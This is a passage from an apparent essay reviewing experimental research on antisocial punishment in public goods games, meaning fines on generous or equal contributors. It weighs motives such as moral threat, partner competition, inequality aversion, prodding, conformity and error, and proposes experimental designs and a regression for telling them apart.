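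This result has not held up well. A 2015 replication with 75 people found no significant difference between the three groups (p = .147). Monin objected that the replication ran online and replaced the eight-minute essay with a short question. The objection is fair for the test of self-affirmation, but it matters less for the basic dislike of refusers. For that dislike, the replication found a gap in the same direction (0.98 for the obedient person and 0.27 for the refuser, p = .097), roughly half the original size in standard deviations. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a second attempt from a collection of student projects and records both as failures. According to Replication Index, the original p-values are also suspiciously similar to one another. People who have gone along with a wrong may well dislike those who refused, but probably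 less than the 2008 experiments suggest. It is doubtful that reminding them of their own good qualities removes the dislike.

### Meat eaters and vegetarians

Minson and Monin (2011), in *Do-Gooder Derogation*, looked for the same resentment in people who had done nothing unusual. They asked 47 meat-eating students to rate the morality of vegetarians and non-vegetarians, and to guess how vegetarians would rate the two groups. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated vegetarians 0.32 points above non-vegetarians, but expected vegetarians to rate themselves 2.89 points above.

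The students then wrote three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half wrote at least one negative word, such as "preachy" or "self-righteous". The more superior they expected vegetarians to feel, the more negative their words were (correlation of −0.52). This could mean that people who dislike vegetarians also assume they are smug, so a second study varied the order of the questions.

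In that study, 255 meat-eating students rated vegetarians on traits such as intelligence and kindness. Half of them first answered questions about how vegetarians would judge them, while the rest answered those questions afterwards. Thinking about the judgement first made the ratings less favourable, with an average of 3.79 compared with 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more negative. The difference is statistically significant but only about a third of a standard deviation. Both averages are on the favourable side of the midpoint, 4, so even the students who thought about being judged first were not exactly hostile to vegetarians.

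The questions gave the students no new information about vegetarians, so the reproach came from the students' own expectations, which were probably exaggerated. In a follow-up survey of 67 people, meat eaters expected vegetarians to rate meat eaters' morality at −1.14, but the vegetarians' average rating was −0.33. D may similarly be fining A for contempt that A hardly feels.

Criticising vegetarians may also have relieved some of the discomfort. Students who had thought about reproach and then rated vegetarians defended meat-eating slightly less than students who had only just been asked about reproach (4.92 compared with 5.15, a marginal difference). A separate group who hadn't been asked about reproach averaged 4.85. Minson and Monin suggest that students who had already criticised vegetarians felt less need to defend eating meat, though they had not predicted the difference and call this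 explanation speculative.

All this evidence concerns ratings, which cost nothing. D has to pay to fine A, and her 20 tokens will still look better than his 2 afterwards. Moral threat is therefore a better explanation of why he might dislike her than of why he would pay to fine her. It also fits poorly with the earlier finding that low contributors stopped targeting high contributors when they could only express disapproval, since disapproval should be enough to put someone down.

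### Wanting generous members gone

Parks and Stone (2010), in *The desire to expel unselfish members from the group*, studied a situation closer to the public goods game. They set out to learn how people react to members who abuse a shared good, and found that participants also wanted to expel members who gave a lot and used little, even though these members left more for everyone else. According to Live Science's *Moochers and Do-Gooders Both Shunned, Study Finds*, participants were indifferent to members who took as much as they gave, but generous members were as unpopular as selfish ones.

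Two further studies found the same thing and ruled out the possibility that generous members merely seemed confused or unpredictable. A fourth examined how participants saw the generous member. Those who thought this person set an undesirable standard wanted the person removed, as did those who thought the person was breaking the rules. Washington State University, where Parks worked, reports that participants often said "the person is making me look bad". They occasionally suspected ulterior motives, one of the defences Monin describes.

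Only the complaint about standards is clearly do-gooder derogation. Someone who objects to rule-breaking might object just as much to any other departure from what the group does. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found that cooperators are punished more where cooperation is common. If people usually punished cooperators for departing from what the group does, this would happen most where cooperation is rare. The finding fits do-gooder derogation better, because a defector looks worse when most people cooperate.

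Kraft's *Generosity Can Breed Contempt* reports another experiment, which used simulated players to control how generous each group member was. The 310 volunteers saw what five supposed group members had contributed and could then punish them. They shunned both the least and the most generous members. However, Kim (2019), in *Different Reactions to Deviant Group Members in the Public Goods Dilemma*, notes that some research finds people prefer members who exceed a norm to those who fall short of it, and suggests that the group's task may explain the conflicting results.

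A minority may resent generous members without being able to win a vote. That would reconcile these findings with the votes that Ertan and colleagues held, which always protected above-average contributors. Low contributors were also more supportive of fining these members, as we would expect if they felt shown up.

### The most generous of twelve

If generous people are punished for making others look bad, the top contributor should be punished more than someone who is just above average. Groups of four are too small to show this clearly, so Kuběna and colleagues used groups of twelve. Their 118 players, mostly students in Prague, played six rounds with fines and changed groups after every round. The table shows how many penalty points players received per round.

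| Contribution | Average penalty points received |
|---|---|
| All players | About 1.6 |
| Above the group's median but not the highest | 0.16 |
| Highest in the group | 0.31 |
| Highest by a wide margin | 0.47 |

Kuběna and colleagues call this the Justine effect, after the virtuous heroine of a novel by the Marquis de Sade. Punishment fell steeply as contributions rose, but it increased slightly among the top quarter of contributors. This increase appeared in eight of the ten groups. Even so, players who gave far more than everyone else received less than a third of the average punishment.

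A minority of players fined the top contributors. Kuběna and colleagues classed 25 players as malicious because they fined high contributors more than lower ones and also fined people who contributed more than the median. Fifteen of them fined a top contributor at least once. As a group, the 25 contributed less than the other players, whether or not fines were allowed.

The players who punished top contributors could have done the same harm for less money. Each penalty point took 10% of the target's earnings, and top contributors earn the least, so taking a given sum from the most generous player cost about one and a half times as much as taking it from the least generous. Someone who only wanted others to have less money would have fined free riders instead.

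Kuběna and colleagues favour "biased envy", the idea that people most enjoy harming those who are least like them. But they concede that the malicious players also fined other free riders and spared people who contributed moderate amounts, which similarity alone can't explain. Moral threat explains the fines on the highest contributors more naturally, and the fines on free riders may have been ordinary punishment, since free riders cost everyone money. Blind revenge is still possible, even though players met new groups every round.

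*New Insights into Conditional Cooperation and Punishment from a Strategy Method Experiment* (2011) did not find this focus on generous players. Participants decided in advance how they would punish each possible combination of contributions. They planned some antisocial fines, but did not direct them specifically at high contributors. People may find it hard to predict how annoyed they will be by a real person who outdoes them, so the fines they plan could fail to reflect that resentment. Or the Justine effect may depend on larger groups, where one player can stand out more.

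D has a practical reason to worry about A. In the same experiment, participants planned to punish a low contributor more when a third player had contributed more. In the worked example, B's fine on D might have been smaller if A had given 10 tokens instead of 20. Looking bad can therefore cost D money even if he feels no guilt.

### Competing to be chosen

Outside the laboratory, people who look bad by comparison may also lose friends, jobs or business partners. Someone who wants to be chosen as a partner can cooperate more or stop others from cooperating so much. In *Why hate the good guy*, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) tested whether people fine cooperators to make them cooperate less.

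Participants played the public goods game in groups of four for five rounds. The experimenters doubled the shared pot, so each donated dollar returned 50 cents to every player. Players could fine each other anonymously, paying 1 dollar for every 3 dollars they took away.

All the groups played the same public goods game, but half also had an observer, who saw what everyone donated. After each round, the observer chose one player for a separate trust game, in which that player could earn more money. In a trust game, one person decides how much money to entrust to another, who then decides how much to give back. Observers had good reason to choose a generous player, who seemed more likely to give money back.

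In The Conversation's *Why we sometimes hate the good guy*, Barclay reports that players punished the top cooperators about five times as much in groups with an observer as in groups without one. He also writes that this punishment succeeded in keeping the top cooperators from giving more. The Association for Psychological Science's *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!” Why the Best Cooperators Sometimes Get Punished* reports that average donations rose from round to round only in groups without an observer. In those groups, players mostly fined people for giving too little.

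It is surprising that average donations didn't rise, because competition to look generous should make people give more. Antisocial punishment is a plausible reason. But donations would also have had less room to rise if the observer had already made people generous in the first round, so Barclay's observation about the top cooperators is more direct evidence that punishment suppressed giving.

Pleasant and Barclay checked several other explanations for the increase in fines on generous people. The observer might have changed how much people gave, and so how many generous people there were to fine. Low contributors might have received more fines for free riding and taken revenge on someone in the next round. Players might have misunderstood the game, so the experimenters asked comprehension questions. According to the paper's abstract, differences in contributions, in punishment of free riders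 or in confusion cannot explain the increase. They also sorted the punishers by whether they had fined only free riders, only cooperators or both.

This is the best evidence for partner competition, because the experimenters created the competition and fines then increased. The result still needs a direct replication, particularly given what happened to the experiments on moral rebels. Even after a fivefold increase, there may be little punishment if there was very little to begin with.

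### Strategy or resentment

Pleasant and Barclay conclude that low cooperators use these fines strategically, to avoid looking bad when others become more generous. The fines did hold generous players back, but that doesn't prove that the punishers intended this.

Fining a more generous player to avoid looking bad seems expensive in this game. Suppose A donates x dollars more than D. D can close the gap by donating x more himself, which costs him x/2 because half of it comes back. He can also fine A to try to make her donate x less, but then he loses his x/2 share of the money she no longer donates and also pays for the fine. Matching her is therefore cheaper, and it also improves his position relative to B and C, which fining A does not.

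Fining A could still be sensible if she would respond to D's extra donations by giving even more, since D might want to stop this bidding war early. He may also be unable to donate more, because donations are already fixed when he decides whom to fine. But a fine at that point can only help him in later rounds, so a purely strategic player should stop fining cooperators in round five, the last round. If the observer's presence increased fines on cooperators just as much in that round, resentment would be the better explanation.

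Players who were not chosen might also have fined the most generous player out of envy for her extra earnings, rather than mainly because she made them look bad. The most generous player in a public goods game is usually the poorest, but being chosen by the observer could change that by giving her another way to earn money. One way to test this would be to have the observer watch without choosing anyone, and to pay the same bonus to a player picked at random. If fines on top cooperators rose only when the observer chose, partner competition would be a much safer conclusion.

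The two mechanisms are also hard to separate in people's own explanations. In Vice's *Why do we hate people who seem too nice*, Barclay sums up the motive as "Hey man, you're making me look bad", which is almost exactly what Parks and Stone's participants said. A person who says this might be worried about his reputation, his conscience or both. Resentment may even be how the strategy works in practice, because people who resent generous rivals might keep more partners without calculating how to.

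### Why risk being seen?

An observer who prefers generous partners should be put off by someone who fines generous people. *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* suggests that even deserved punishment can drive partners away, since a good cooperator may leave a punitive partner for a more forgiving one when partners are easy to replace. Fining a cooperator should put observers off more than fining someone who deserves it.

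Pleasant and Barclay's participants could fine others without damaging their own reputations, because the observer saw donations but not who had imposed a fine. The experiment therefore shows what people do when they can undermine a rival in secret. The Association for Psychological Science's account suggests that in real life people would do this subtly or indirectly, for instance by questioning a colleague's motives, to protect their reputations.

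People seem to take this risk into account, since they fined cooperators less often when Cinyabuguma and colleagues made those fines visible to the group. But those participants had to fear further fines as well as a bad reputation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of partner choice. Letting the observer in Pleasant and Barclay's game also see the fines would isolate it. If partner competition is the motive, most of the additional fines on the most cooperative players should disappear, because each one would make the punisher a less attractive partner.

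## Causes that need no hostility to cooperators

In each explanation so far, the punisher is either hostile to the target or afraid of them. People can also fine a cooperator by mistake, or because they dislike unequal payoffs, want her to give even more, or object to anything unusual, and the fine looks the same in the data whatever the reason.

### Evening out the payoffs

Thöni showed that someone who dislikes inequality can fine a cooperator, even though cooperators are the poorest members of the group. This can happen when one cooperator pays to fine a free rider and another does not.

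His simplest example has three players with 20 tokens each, and every token contributed to the project pays 0.5 tokens to each player. An enforcer and a bystander contribute everything, while a free rider contributes nothing. The enforcer hates earning less than others. Her α in the Fehr-Schmidt function is 4, so each token by which she trails another player bothers her as much as losing 2 tokens. The other two care only about their own money and never pay to fine anyone. The impact ratio is 3.

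| | Before fines | She fines only the free rider | She fines both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer's earnings | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Bystander's earnings | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Free rider's earnings | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Enforcer's satisfaction | −20 | −10 | 0 |

If she spends 10 tokens on the free rider, she catches up with him but falls 10 behind the bystander, so her satisfaction is 10 − 2 × 10 = −10. She can spend another 10 to take 20 from the bystander and 10 more from the free rider. All three then have nothing, which she prefers because nobody is ahead of her.

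Her fine on the bystander counts as antisocial, since he contributed as much as she did. But he also left her to pay for disciplining the free rider, and Thöni remarks that the fine might therefore not be so "perverse". An α of 4 is extreme, but an enforcer with a lower α would not fine the free rider alone, because in this example both fines become worthwhile once α exceeds 2.

An enforcer's choice also depends on what she expects others to do. In a group of two enforcers, a bystander and a free rider, the enforcers can split the cost of fining the free rider. Each enforcer then ends up with 20 tokens and the bystander with 24. Neither enforcer wants to fine the free rider if she expects the other not to.

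This explains fines on equal contributors much better than fines on generous ones. In another of Thöni's examples, the players contribute 0, 9, 11 and 20 tokens under the 16-city rules. The player who gave 9 fines the free rider 16 tokens and the member who gave 11 5 tokens, which leaves her and both of them with 20. She doesn't fine the member who gave all 20, who has only 16. D's fine on A can't have this cause, because D is already the richest member and the fine puts him further ahead of A.

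The theory makes two predictions that researchers can test without knowing anyone's beliefs. The richest member of a group should never fine anyone, and nobody should fine an equal or higher contributor without also fining a lower one. The first prediction fails badly, since the richest members do more antisocial punishing than others in most cities. The second also fails, since 75.5% of antisocial punishment in the 16-city data came from people who fined no free rider in that round, from 57.7% in Riyadh to 93.3% in Boston. Thöni found similar shares in an experiment where nobody met the same person twice (75%) and in single-round games (72%).

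In theory, one enforcer could fine the free rider while another fined the bystander, but players who can't talk to each other would struggle to arrange that. So inequality aversion probably explains at most a quarter of antisocial punishment, even though opportunities to fine a bystander were common. In the experiment with changing partners, when three members gave more than the average and one gave less, at least one of the three failed to fine the free rider about 60% of the time.

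A dislike of inequality may well contribute to other fines. In the same experiment, middling contributors took more from free riders than did the highest contributors, who can less easily afford to level the payoffs. Claessens and colleagues also found that egalitarian patterns of punishment were among the most common, but anyone who followed one exactly would have fined only thieves.

### Prodding people to give more

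In the worked example, C gave only 10 tokens but might still fine B, who gave 16, in the hope that B will give 20 next time. This could be profitable because C gets back 0.4 tokens for every extra token B contributes. C recovers the cost of a one-point fine if B contributes 2.5 more tokens in total over the remaining rounds. After the first round, with nine still to play, that is less than 0.3 extra tokens per round.

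The group needs a much bigger response to break even. The fine destroys 4 tokens, and each extra token B contributes adds only 0.6 to the group's total earnings, so B would have to contribute almost 7 more tokens. Prodding can therefore benefit the punisher while making the group poorer.

If people fine cooperators to prod them into giving more, they should spare anyone who has already given everything, and they should stop in the last round. Fines should also shrink as the target's contribution approaches the maximum. Herrmann and colleagues found that antisocial fines did fall as the target's contribution rose in most cities, which they consider consistent with prodding. I think this is fairly weak evidence, because people who dislike low contributions would show the same pattern even if they had no hope of changing anyone. It is better evidence that resentment of the most generous members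 is not the main cause.

People also fine cooperators in single-round games, where there is no later round in which a fine could prod them to give more. D's fine on A can't be meant to prod A to give more either, since A has no more tokens to give.

Prodding doesn't seem to work very well either. Antisocial fines went with lower later contributions in Bonn, Minsk, Samara and Istanbul, but no such link was found in the other 12 cities. Sylwester and colleagues suggest that a fine can sometimes stop a cooperator from cutting back, or even encourage her to give more. But a fine meant to raise contributions should raise them, not just leave them no lower. Contributions may also have fallen in the other 12 cities by too little to detect in each city alone, since Fu and Putterman found a fall when they pooled cities.

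The results may be poor partly because the target has to guess what the fine means. B doesn't know that it came from C, and could take it as a demand to give more or as a complaint that he gave too much.

Prodding could also explain why people who contribute nothing pay to fine others. In *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans*, Burton-Chellew and Guerin (2021) made a minority of their 420 participants immune to punishment. Earlier experiments had not separated two reasons to cooperate, the fear of fines and the presence of other cooperators, but the immune players had only the second. On average they learned to stop cooperating, even though cooperation around them remained high, and they often continued to punish.

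Burton-Chellew and Guerin call it hypocritical when players who are immune to fines free ride but fine others for free riding. They conclude that cooperation and punishment don't form a single altruistic trait. The fines could be a selfish way to make others contribute, since an immune free rider still profits from their contributions. Some people may also just like punishing. Immune players have no fines to avenge or fear, so neither revenge nor pre-emptive retaliation is necessary for punishment. The result is less informative about antisocial punishment, which targets cooperators, because the hypocritical fines are for free riding.

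### Objecting to anything unusual

Conformists object to people who depart from what most of the group does, even if the departure helps everyone. We would expect them to fine free riders where most people give a lot, and generous members where most people give little. This would fit the results from the 16 cities, since antisocial punishment was most common in those with low contributions.

Irwin and Horne (2013), in *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment*, tested the idea in a laboratory experiment on descriptive norms, which are what most people do. They found that these norms encouraged the punishment of unusually generous members but not of free riders. The result for free riders is hard to explain by a general motive to enforce conformity, which should lead people to punish deviation in either direction. Perhaps people think a free rider deserves punishment whatever everyone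 else does, but need the norm as a reason to punish someone generous.

*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports two online experiments, with 1,039 people, that provide evidence against conformity as the motive for punishment. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner in each of 25 scored rounds. The experimenters told them whether most partners would cooperate, and programmed either 60% or 40% of the partners to do so. If people punish only to enforce conformity, defectors in the uncooperative condition should fine cooperators as often as cooperators in the other condition fine defectors. The defectors did so far less often. The paper's other evidence against conformity is that antisocial punishment rose when cooperation was common.

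These experiments make it very unlikely that people punish mainly to enforce conformity. They are weaker evidence on whether conformity causes some antisocial punishment in groups. A split of 60 to 40 doesn't make either choice very unusual, and a series of strangers isn't a group with its own customs. The paper suggests that larger groups may create more pressure to conform, and notes that most of the evidence for conformity comes from public goods games.

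People can also enforce a custom that makes them worse off. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) tested whether fines would keep people contributing to the group in a game where contributing was inefficient. As the title suggests, fines can support bad norms as well as good ones. A player who holds back in such a game helps the group, so fining him is antisocial in the ordinary sense, even though he looks like a free rider.

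Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that people may be suspicious of anyone who seems too generous. They point to bargaining experiments in which some people reject offers of more than half the money, even though rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing.

Suspicion, or reluctance to owe someone a favour, is a more plausible reason for rejecting 70 out of 100 than a wish to get ahead or an aversion to inequality. Someone who rejects the offer gives up 70 so that the other player loses 30. They can't be trying to get ahead, because accepting would have put them 40 ahead. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function of inequality aversion, accepting is worth 70 − 40β, which is worse than nothing only if β is above 1.75, and Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1.

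It is less clear why this would lead D to fine A. Rejecting an offer avoids the gift, but D has already received his share of A's contribution and keeps it when he fines her. A is also anonymous and has helped everyone equally, so she can hardly ask him for a favour in return. Washington State University reports that the people who wanted to expel generous members only occasionally suspected ulterior motives.

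Looking at fines from other high contributors could separate suspicion from do-gooder derogation. Someone who gave 18 tokens has little reason to feel shown up by someone who gave 20, but could still suspect her motives.

### Mistakes, confusion and the urge to press a button

Players can't assign fewer than zero deduction points, so someone who means to assign none can only err by fining someone. When everyone contributes 20 tokens, every accidental fine counts as antisocial under the 16-city definition, because no one contributed less than the player who fined them. If all four members contribute different amounts, half of randomly placed fines count as antisocial.

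A single fine on a harmless player is poor evidence of any motive, because even rare mistakes add up over several games. Claessens and colleagues assumed in their main model that people make the wrong choice 5% of the time. At that rate, about 26% of people who never meant to punish anyone would fine a harmless player at least once in the six games. When the researchers let the model estimate the error rate, the estimate was 3%, which would reduce that share to 17%.

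None of the 2,010 participants fined only the players who had taken nothing, but quite a few fined everyone in every game, however little damage the fine did. They may have enjoyed doing harm, or may just have used the option because it was there. Of all participants, 38% didn't believe that their decisions affected real people's money, which could have made them careless, although Claessens and colleagues doubt that it changed the results.

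*People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* uses a model that separates unspecific fines from fines provoked by cooperation. When both players have cooperated, neither has an obvious reason to fine the other, so the model treats the rate of fines in that situation as a general "punishment bias", b. It then assumes that

chance that a defector fines a cooperator = p + (1 − p) × b

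where p is the chance that the partner's cooperation itself provokes a fine. Suppose cooperators fine each other 5% of the time and defectors fine cooperators 15% of the time. Then p is about 10.5%, and a little under a third of the defectors' fines would have happened anyway.

In the experiment where partners couldn't fine participants, the bias was higher when most partners defected, possibly because participants were venting their frustration, so it isn't necessarily error. The 16-city figures include fines between equal cooperators, so this model would attribute some of the fines in those figures to bias.

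Some people may also be quicker to punish than others, whoever the target is. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014) titled their paper *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*. Raihani and Bshary describe a single-round public goods game by Weber and others in which free riders punished others just as much as cooperators did. If punishing has little to do with contributing, some keen punishers will be low contributors, and their fines will mostly count as antisocial however they choose their targets.

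The same people don't usually fine both cooperators and free riders at once, though. In the experiment with changing partners that Thöni re-analysed, those who imposed an antisocial fine also fined a free rider 25% of the time, compared with 50% for those who imposed no antisocial fine. Some of this gap arises because low contributors have fewer members to fine who gave less than they did.

Mistakes can't explain most antisocial punishment. Random fines should continue at any price, but defectors in the Zurich experiment by Falk and colleagues stopped fining cooperators when a fine cost them as much as it cost the target. Mistakes also shouldn't vary enormously between similar groups of students, but Thöni reports that the richest members took an average of 0.26 tokens from each equal or higher contributor in Boston and 4.03 in Athens.

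The urge to press a button just because it is available also looks fairly weak, since almost nobody pressed it in the one-sided version of the game by Simunovic and colleagues.

Confusion is harder to rule out, because someone who misunderstands the rules can still behave consistently. Suppose D thinks A's contributions reduce his own earnings. He will fine her every round unless fining becomes too expensive, just as a spiteful or resentful free rider would. Comprehension questions should catch some of these players, but researchers also need to check whether antisocial punishment remains after removing them.

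## Reading the motive from a pattern of sanctions

When D spends three points to punish A, the data show only the punisher, the target and the amount. Nearly every motive covered so far would produce the same entry. To find out why D punished A, a researcher has to change something about the game and see whether D's punishment changes too.

The table shows what to expect from each motive when it acts alone and nothing else changes. A reprimand here means a message of disapproval that costs neither side money.

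| Motive | Fines in round one? | More after receiving fines? | More when expecting a fine? | Main target | Stops if fines can't change the payoff gap? | More if an observer picks partners? | Would a reprimand do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenge | No | Yes | No | Suspected punisher | No | No | Probably not |
| Pre-emptive retaliation | Yes | Only if fines cause fear | Yes | Expected punisher | No | No | Probably not |
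| Spite, to get ahead | Yes | No | No | Anyone, or the highest earner if rank matters | Yes | No | No |
| Spite, to do harm | Yes | No | No | Anyone | No, but harm costs more | No | No |
| Derogation, from moral threat | Yes | No | No | Highest contributor | No | No | Yes |
| Derogation, from partner competition | Yes | No | No | Highest contributor | No | Yes | Only if it makes her give less |
| Inequality aversion | Yes | No | No | Highest earner | Mostly | No | No |
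| Prodding | Yes, but not in the last round | No | No | Anyone who could give more | No | No | Yes |
| Conformity | Yes | No | No | Most unusual contributor | No | No | Yes |
| Mistakes | Yes | No | No | Nobody in particular | No | No | Yes |

Some entries, such as the first "No" for revenge, follow from the definition of the motive. The entries in the last column are less certain because they depend on what would satisfy the punisher. For example, an angry message might be enough revenge for some people.

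### One fine under different conditions

Take the group that contributed 20, 16, 10 and 2, and suppose D fines A in round one. He has no earlier fine to avenge. He can't be evening out payoffs either, since he is the richest member and she is the poorest, and he can't be prodding her to give more, because she has already given everything. No observer is choosing partners. That leaves pre-emptive retaliation, both kinds of spite, moral threat, conformity and a mistake. (Conformity is still possible because A is the most unusual person D can fine. Her contribution is 8 tokens from the average of 12, while B's is 4 away and C's is 2.)

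Now change one condition at a time, and let D know about it before he decides.

- Announce that the game will last only one round. If D still fines A, he isn't trying to deter later fines, though he may be angry about one he expects now.
- Take away A's ability to fine. If D continues, neither form of pre-emptive retaliation can explain it.
- Make each fine cost as much as it removes. D now pays 3 tokens to take 3 from A, so his lead over her stays at 18. If he continues, he isn't doing it for a bigger lead over her.
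- Let a lottery give C 30 extra tokens. C now has 59.2 and D falls to second place. If D cares about rank or equality, he should start fining C. If he resents A's contribution, he should stick with A.
- Have A contribute 10 tokens instead of 20, and remove the 10 she keeps. The project now pays each member 15.2, which leaves A with 15.2 and D with 33.2. He is still 18 ahead of her, so a spiteful D has as much reason to fine her as before. If he fines her less, her contribution mattered to him, because it shamed him, looked odd or made him expect a fine.
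- Add an observer who will choose one member for a separate paid game, as Pleasant and Barclay did. If fines on A increase, partner competition is a likely reason.
- Replace fines with reprimands. If D reprimands A, he wants something other than to cost her money.

Researchers can also combine these changes. Suppose D fines A in a single-round game with no observer, where she can't fine him and each point he spends removes one of hers. He may be reacting to moral threat, enjoying the harm, enforcing conformity or making a mistake. If he is making random mistakes, he should fine B and C just as often. To test for conformity, the researcher could have B and C contribute 20 as well. A would no longer be unusual, which would remove the conformity motive, but D's contribution of 2 would look at least as bad as before.

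D's behaviour is usually harder to interpret when he stops fining A than when he continues. If he stops at one for one, he may have wanted a bigger lead, or he may enjoy harming her but not enough to pay three times the price.

D also can't play the same first round seven times, because after the first he has experience and may have fines to avenge. If researchers give different conditions to different groups, they learn which motives matter on average but not which one D has. They can instead have each person make decisions in several separate games, as Claessens and colleagues did with their six games.

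### Estimating several motives at once

Researchers with data on many fines can try to estimate the motives together. They would take every occasion on which person i could have fined someone, j, who had contributed at least as much, and fit

Fᵢⱼₜ = aᵢ + r·Rᵢₜ + p·Eᵢⱼₜ + s·Kₜ + h·Hᵢⱼₜ + q·(Hᵢⱼₜ × Oₜ) + w·Wᵢⱼₜ + error

where t is the round.

| Term | What it measures | What it should pick up |
|---|---|---|
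| F | Points i assigns to j | The outcome |
| a | How readily i fines anyone | Habit and frequent mistakes |
| R | Points i received in the previous round (zero in round one) | Revenge |
| E | Points i expects from j in this round | Pre-emptive retaliation |
| K | 1 if a fine removes more than it costs, 0 if it is one for one | Spite |
| H | How many more tokens j contributed than i | Moral threat |
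| H × O | The same number if an observer is choosing partners, otherwise zero | Partner competition |
| W | How many more tokens j has than i before fines | Inequality aversion or rivalry for rank |

The coefficient r, for example, is the number of extra points that i assigns for each point received, holding the other terms fixed. This equation extends the regression that Herrmann and colleagues used to look for revenge.

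In the standard game, this regression can't separate h from w. A contributed 18 more tokens than D and has 18 fewer. In every pair, the bigger contributor has fewer tokens by exactly the difference in contributions, so H and W are always the same number with opposite signs. If D assigns more points to bigger contributors, he also assigns more to poorer members, and no amount of data will show whether he cares about contributions or wealth. Random bonuses like C's 30 tokens solve this problem.

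Fear and revenge are also hard to separate. Suppose each point D receives makes him expect another half point from A, and he assigns her 0.4 points for each point he expects. A regression that omits his expectation (E) would give an r of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4), even if D had no wish for revenge.

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they expect, though the timing of the question may affect the results. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, asked participants how many points they thought each group member had assigned to them. They asked after participants had chosen their own fines, and someone who has just fined A may say he expected her to fine him to make his own fine look reasonable. Asking first may instead put the idea of a fine into his head.

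Having a computer impose some of the first-round fines at random would show whether being fined causes people to fine others, or whether quarrelsome people just tend to both receive and impose fines. It wouldn't show whether people who fine others after being fined act from revenge or fear. If D can't tell who fined him, a random fine may both anger and frighten him, and if he knows it came from the computer, he has nobody to take revenge on.

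Most people also fine nobody most of the time. In their supplement, Weber and colleagues deal with this by estimating first whether someone fines at all, and then how many points they assign if they do. In their first experiment, participants used only 43 of the 213 analysed chances to fine. A study of antisocial punishment has even fewer fines to work with, and would have to divide them among six or seven motives.

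Another problem is that motives may differ between people. If half the low contributors only want revenge and the other half only resent generosity, r and h will both be positive. The regression then describes an average person with both motives, although nobody in the data has both. Motives may also interact within one person. D might resent A's 20 tokens only after being fined, and the regression would need another term, R × H, to detect that.

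Claessens and colleagues instead assumed that each person followed one of ten patterns, including choosing at random, and estimated how common each was. The results depended on which patterns they included. When they added an unplanned pattern, fining only those who stole from a third person, support for the egalitarian pattern weakened and a wish to avoid having less than others looked more common.

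Some measures are easier to calculate but less informative. One is the retaliation correlation, which is roughly r without the other terms. Another is the targeting slope, which is how much the punishment a member receives rises with that member's contribution. In the original example, B assigned four points to D and D assigned three to A, which gives a slope of about −0.09 points per token. The slope is negative because D, who contributed least, received the most points, but it doesn't show that D's punishment of A was antisocial.

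### Revenge or inequality?

A series of online experiments was designed to separate revenge from dislike of inequality. One player could steal 20 cents from another, who could then pay to fine the thief. The experimenters varied how much money each player started with, so the theft left some victims ahead of the thief, some level and some behind. People who fine for revenge should fine thieves in all three cases, while people who fine because they dislike inequality should do so only when they end up behind.

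"Revenge" here means retaliating for a theft, not for an earlier fine. Nobody had been fined before, and the thief couldn't impose a fine in return.

Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, found that victims fined thieves more than non-thieves only when the theft left the victim with less than the thief. Bone and Raihani (2015), in *Human punishment is motivated by both a desire for revenge...*, ran a larger version with 2,456 potential punishers in the United States and added a one-for-one fine, in which the punisher pays as much as the target loses, so the gap between them stays the same. This test depends on having only two players, because in a larger group even a one-for-one fine on the richest member can make the group more equal.

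In *Exploring the Motivations for Punishment*, Bone, McAuliffe and Raihani (2016) compared 962 potential punishers in the United States with 176 in India. The table shows the share who fined their partner.

| Sample and impact ratio | Partner didn't steal | Theft left victim level or ahead | Theft left victim behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2015, ratio of 3 | 4% | 19% | 34% |
| United States 2015, one for one | 3% | 6% | 10% |
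| United States 2016, ratio of 3 | Rare | 11% | 27% |
| India 2016, ratio of 3 | Similar to the next column | 19% | 50% |

The American results support both motives. Theft made people more likely to fine even when it didn't leave them behind, and more likely still when it did. In the 2015 study, victims could choose the size of the fine. Among those who ended up behind and fined at the better price, the most common choice was exactly the amount that made the two players equal. Victims who were level or ahead had no gap to close, and those who fined mostly chose the largest fine available. That choice fits revenge, though it also gave them the biggest possible lead.

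Bone and colleagues tested two explanations for why the 2012 result was different and found no significant effect of either. The first was that a fall from $1.10 to $0.90, as in the 2015 experiment, feels worse than one from $0.70 to $0.50 because the first digit changes. The second was that people fine more when the fine costs a smaller share of their money. Nationality was a better explanation. The 2012 experiment had combined 130 people from India with 97 from the United States, and when Bone and colleagues separated the two groups, they found the same national patterns as in their own data.

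In the 2012 data, Indian participants were also more likely to fine partners who had done nothing: 16% did so, compared with 3% of Americans. Bone and colleagues suggest that these fines reflect competition for status, because the single-round game rules out retaliation and deterrence. They note that Indians scored lower than Americans on the measure of civic norms that Herrmann and colleagues had linked to antisocial punishment.

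But a comparison of two countries can't show which national difference matters. Indian participants also fined more in every situation, so their fines on harmless partners may just reflect a general readiness to punish. Bone and colleagues propose testing the status explanation with one-for-one fines, which take as much from the punisher as from the target. Among Americans, making fines one for one hardly affected how often people fined harmless partners (4% and 3% in 2015), and Bone and Raihani suspected that some of those fines were mistakes.

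The next experiment was designed to create inequality without theft. *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (Deutchman, Bračič, Raihani and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered study of 2,426 people in the United States. In one condition, the partner could steal from the participant. In the other, the partner could give the participant money at no personal cost or let it disappear. People were more likely to fine a partner who had more than they did, even when no theft had occurred, according to an article by two of the researchers in The Conversation. Theft had a stronger effect, as the paper's title indicates.

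The condition without theft doesn't remove all reason for revenge. A partner who lets money disappear instead of giving it away for free has been unkind, and the participant may want to retaliate. Having a computer assign unequal incomes at random would avoid this problem. According to Bone and Raihani, in an earlier experiment by Dawes and others that did this, people still paid to reduce the incomes of the richest players.

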